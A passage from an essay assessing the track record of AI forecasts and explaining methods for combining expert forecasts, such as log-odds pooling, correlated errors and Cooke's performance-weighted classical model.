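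Other forecasting records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median survey respondent predicted a FrontierMath score of 40 percent at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The survey was also fairly close on two other tests and almost exactly right on a third, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. The respondents were forecasting only about a year ahead.

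Some forecasts had AI progressing faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75 percent. At that rate, a change forecast to take a year takes 16 months. But even this scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

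Predictions about use have done worse than predictions about capability. Employers can take a long time to reorganise a job around a system after it passes a test. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of five settled predictions by prominent people as missed. The site is anonymous and picks the most publicised predictions, so its score is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. The one correct prediction, of the Olympiad medal, was about capability. Three of the four misses were about AI at work: that it would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code and join the workforce as independent agents by 2025.

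LEAP should eventually allow a better comparison between fields. Its *Wave 2* (2025) put the same questions to 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, and people from companies and policy institutes. These forecasts were cautious too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60 percent or more on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030.

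The panel's members have since become more confident about AI's abilities. In February 2026 they considered the rapid scenario more likely than respondents to the Karger survey had, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. This supports Karger and colleagues' view that most people's economic forecasts depend little on their opinions about AI's abilities.

### Effects so far

Forecasters who expected AI to have had little effect on the economy by now were right. Todd, who expects more of AI than most people, predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. He finds no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

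Rapid progress in AI can coincide with ordinary economic growth partly because AI companies' revenue is small relative to the economy. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, about 0.3 percent of American GDP, and some of that came from customers abroad. Their customers may gain much more than they pay, as users of free internet services do, but GDP could leave out much of that gain.

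The evidence on jobs is mixed. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. They found little effect on older workers or in less exposed fields. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no greater at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that most economists still see little disruption but have begun to take the possibility of it seriously.

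The clearest acceleration so far is in AI itself, which has improved faster since 2024. In the explosive-growth models, progress speeds up as AI takes over the research that improves it. But the models also assume that better AI raises output across the economy and that the extra output pays for more research. Investors have so far supplied much of the money for computers in advance of that extra output, as they did for internet cables in the 1990s, so the spending is not yet evidence that output gains from AI will fund further research.

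## How far past records should change the weight given to AI forecasts

AI experts, economists and superforecasters make different forecasts about AI, and anyone who has to plan around a single number must decide how much each group should count. The history of technology forecasting suggests an answer, but it depends on three premises:

1. Training gives people in a field a shared starting assumption.
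2. On past technological breaks, that assumption led them wrong in a known direction.
3. AI resembles those breaks in whatever respect caused the error.

If all three are true, it makes sense to correct the field's AI forecasts or give them less weight. Someone could use this argument against economists because Paul Krugman underestimated the internet, or against engineers because General Groves expected the Soviet bomb later than it came.

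### Training and what comes with it

Nobody can separate the effect of Groves's training from the effects of his access to secrets or his government's interests. People with similar training also often reach very different conclusions about AI, even in the same organisations and with the same data, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked.

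If engineers usually predict dates that are too late, a reader can correct for that without knowing the cause, but only while training, access to secrets and interests go together as they did before. With AI they don't. In the 1940s, people with access to secrets tended to give later dates. Some leaders of AI companies, who see unreleased systems, now give very early ones, and their firms benefit if investors expect fast progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms spending most on AI often make the most aggressive forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. Groves's record is therefore a poor guide to the errors of an engineer at an AI company.

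### Too few cases, in both directions

Forecasters in the same field haven't always erred in the same direction. Economists were too cautious about the internet, but their caution about atomic power was justified. Many biologists were too pessimistic about the cost of sequencing or too optimistic about treatments.

Even a consistent record would prove little, because nuclear energy, computing, the internet and genomics are only four cases. If a field's forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would still miss in the same direction one time in eight. All four technologies also succeeded, so doubters look worse here than they would in a sample that included failures.

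Scored forecasts about AI itself are better evidence, and most of them have underestimated what AI would be able to do. AI researchers made this mistake too, so it is a reason to raise most people's capability forecasts, whatever their field. It is a much weaker reason to give less weight to economists, whose cautious forecasts of AI's economic effects have held up so far.

Experts also change their minds, and if they have already learned from an old error, correcting for it again makes their forecasts worse. In Nordhaus's 1994 survey, natural scientists' estimates of climate damage were nine times as high as economists'. Multiplying the 10 percent loss that economists expected in 2015 by nine would have given 90 percent. AI researchers can change their minds even faster. Sarma and colleagues report that the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved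 from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023.

### If AI speeds up research

Economists who expect ordinary growth often cite the slow spread of electricity and computers. But AI might itself do some of the work of reorganising factories and offices, along with the research that improves AI. If so, the old delays would be a poor guide.

Sarma and colleagues describe a model by Tom Davidson in which AI that automates part of AI research speeds up the automation of the rest. In many versions of the model, AI goes from slightly accelerating research to being able to replace the researchers in only a few years. The result depends mainly on how fast AI takes over research tasks, which is very uncertain. Nobody has systematically replicated the model.

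If AI differs from earlier breaks in this way, the historical record is weaker evidence about AI. Krugman's mistake no longer shows that economists are too cautious about it, nor does the success of the atomic power forecasts show that caution is wise. The sensible response is to widen everyone's forecast ranges and track the share of AI research that AI does. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising the assumptions behind slower forecasts if that share passes 50 percent.

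### Averaging two probabilities

Suppose an AI researcher gives some development a 60 percent chance and an economist gives it 20 percent. A common way to combine these forecasts is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the forecasts have odds of 1.5 and 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of these numbers, 0.41 and −1.39.

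With equal weights, the average log odds are −0.49, which correspond to odds of 0.61 and a probability of about 38 percent. Giving the AI researcher a weight of 0.7 and the economist 0.3 raises the average to −0.13 and the probability to about 47 percent. Reversing the weights gives 30 percent. Two readers who used these opposite weights would end up 17 points apart, less than half the 40-point gap between the experts.

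A reader could instead correct the economist's forecast. Doubling the economist's odds turns 20 percent into 33 percent, and the equally weighted pool then comes to 46 percent. This has nearly the same effect as the 0.7 and 0.3 weights, so anyone who both corrects the forecast and changes the weights should have a separate reason for each.

If forecasts are pooled by averaging log-odds, evidence that doubles everyone's odds also doubles the pooled odds, so people can update before or after pooling and get the same result. But *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100 percent. Suppose one person gives slow, moderate and rapid AI progress chances of 60, 35 and 5 percent, and another gives 20, 45 and 35 percent. Averaging the log-odds of each scenario separately gives 38, 40 and 14 percent, a total of only 92, while averaging the probabilities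 gives 40, 40 and 20. For a single question with moderate forecasts, the choice of method hardly matters. The weights can matter more. Giving the first person a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, instead of equal weights, raises the average probability of slow progress from 40 to 48 percent.

Both methods can produce forecasts too close to 50 percent when people hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50 percent, and each finds separate evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Each will forecast 80 percent, so their average will also be 80 percent, but someone with both pieces of evidence would forecast 94 percent. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in a general model of partly shared information, a small push away from 50 percent is more likely to help than harm. Satopää, Baron and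 colleagues developed a log-odds formula with one adjustable number in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014) and tested it on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. AI researchers and economists see many of the same test results and news reports, so a large push would be hard to justify.

### When ten forecasters count as two

Averaging cancels errors only if forecasters make different ones. If each of n forecasters has errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two correlate at r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

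n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred count as 1.98, and adding more never raises the count above two. Clemen and Winkler found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that such limits can be very low.

Correlations of this size are realistic. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, looked at where the true answers fell within the ranges given by experts on 40 panels, and found an average correlation between experts of 0.39. At that level, ten experts provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Experts on a panel usually have similar training, read the same literature and often know each other. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* emphasises the overlap in the evidence they use.

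A mix of fields can therefore help even when no field is more accurate. If errors correlated at 0.5 within a field but only 0.2 between fields, five economists and five AI researchers would count as 2.5 independent forecasters, compared with 1.8 for ten from one field. The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the benefit would disappear if both fields relied on the same evidence. But the two fields don't have to be equally accurate. At a correlation of 0.2, the average of one economist's forecast and one AI researcher's would beat the better of the two unless the other's typical error was more than about 50 percent larger.

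### Weights from test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way of weighting experts by their performance, regardless of their field. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains the method. Besides the questions the organisers want answered, experts answer perhaps ten test questions from their own subject. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the organisers do or soon will. For each question, the experts usually give a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the truth.

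The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. The accuracy score is the probability that someone with well-calibrated ranges would do at least this badly by chance. In a simplified version, an expert whose ranges miss two of ten answers scores 0.26, and one whose ranges miss four scores 0.013. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't get a large weight just by giving wide ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off usually get no weight.

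Accuracy affects an expert's weight most. If one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, and another scores 0.01 and 2, the first gets 96 percent of the weight. For AI, test questions could cover a benchmark score or an AI company's revenue six months ahead.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when scored on the same questions used to set the weights, which is an easy test. Colson and Cooke then set the weights using 80 percent of the test questions, scored the results on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, but their average advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and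 Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

Performance weights had the advantage because they produced narrower ranges. On new questions, their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but their information score was about twice as high, which roughly means their ranges were half as wide. Someone who mainly wants to avoid outcomes outside the forecast range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

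These comparisons also use Cooke's own scoring formula, a problem that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises about earlier work. It is somewhat reassuring that performance weights also did well when Justin Eggstaff and colleagues checked which method's middle estimate was closer to the truth on new questions. The performance-weighted estimate was closer in 74 percent of 75 million comparisons, but these came from only 62 studies, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

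Other researchers found less benefit from performance weights. Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference in a similar test of 40 studies.

Cooke argues that testing performance weights by leaving out one question is unfair to them. In Cooke's example, one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the pooled forecast gives that tail a 32 percent chance instead of 50 percent. The objection is sound, but Cooke helped write both favourable reviews, so a large independent test would be valuable.

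The differences in accuracy between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts whose answers came from different people. If accuracy were just luck, the real panels should have resembled the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. This shows lasting differences between individuals, but not between whole professions.

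### The case for equal weights

Few AI forecasters have a record long enough to determine how much weight their forecasts should get. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. By 2025, only 38 questions from the 2022 forecasting tournament had known outcomes. Ten test questions can identify a forecaster whose ranges hardly ever contain the true value, but they can't reliably separate two fairly good forecasters.

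Economists who combine forecasts have often found that simple averages beat elaborate weights, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis's explanation, which is that weights estimated from a short record are so noisy that they are often further from the best weights than equal weights are. Sudden changes in what people are forecasting also make estimated weights unstable, which is a particular concern with technological breaks. *Forecast combinations* (2022) adds that even the best possible weights often improve on equal ones too little to make up for the noise in estimating them.

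Unequal weights can also increase forecast error more than they can reduce it. Suppose one group's typical error is 20 percent larger than another's, and their errors correlate at 0.5. Compared with equal weights, giving 70 percent of the weight to the better group lowers the average squared error by about 4 percent, while giving 70 percent to the worse group raises it by about 15 percent. Unequal weights then lower the expected squared error only if the reader is at least 78 percent sure which group is better.

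One compromise is to weight experts by their past performance without letting one or two dominate. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports simulations with eight experts and 20 test questions. Weights proportional to the experts' scores reduced errors on new questions by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights. The usual method, which chooses a cut-off to maximise the pool's score, put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and improved little or not at all on equal weights.

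Asking for ranges can help even when nobody has a track record. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of American ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, and the true number was 200. Pooling their full ranges with equal weights gave a middle estimate close to 200. Across 49 studies, averaging middle estimates typically gave errors 46 percent larger than pooling the ranges did.

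### Weighting by question

A person may deserve more weight on some questions than on others. In an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens, described in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, teachers at a technical college answered technical questions more accurately and informatively than their students did. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested the same idea with language models as the experts. Equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong, but when the pool included unreliable models, weights set separately for each subject gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness.

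AI forecasts divide naturally into forecasts of what AI will be able to do and forecasts of its effects. Small differences in the question can matter more than who answers it. In the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

AI researchers could estimate the probability of rapid progress, and economists could estimate the growth that would follow. Suppose AI researchers give the rapid scenario in the survey by Karger and colleagues a 60 percent chance. Economists expect growth of 3.3 percent a year to 2030 in that scenario and about 2.3 percent, on average, in the others. The combined forecast is 0.6 × 3.3 + 0.4 × 2.3, or 2.9 percent. If the chance of rapid progress were 20 percent, the combined forecast would be 2.5 percent.

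For the late 2040s, the forecast of effects matters more. If the rapid scenario has a 60 percent chance, replacing the economists' forecast of 3.5 percent growth in that scenario with the AI experts' 5.3 percent adds about 1.1 points to expected growth. Neither group has a record of forecasting growth in an economy with AI that capable, so there is little basis for weighting their growth forecasts unequally. Capability forecasts can be checked much sooner, and researchers could use test questions to identify the better forecasters within a few years.
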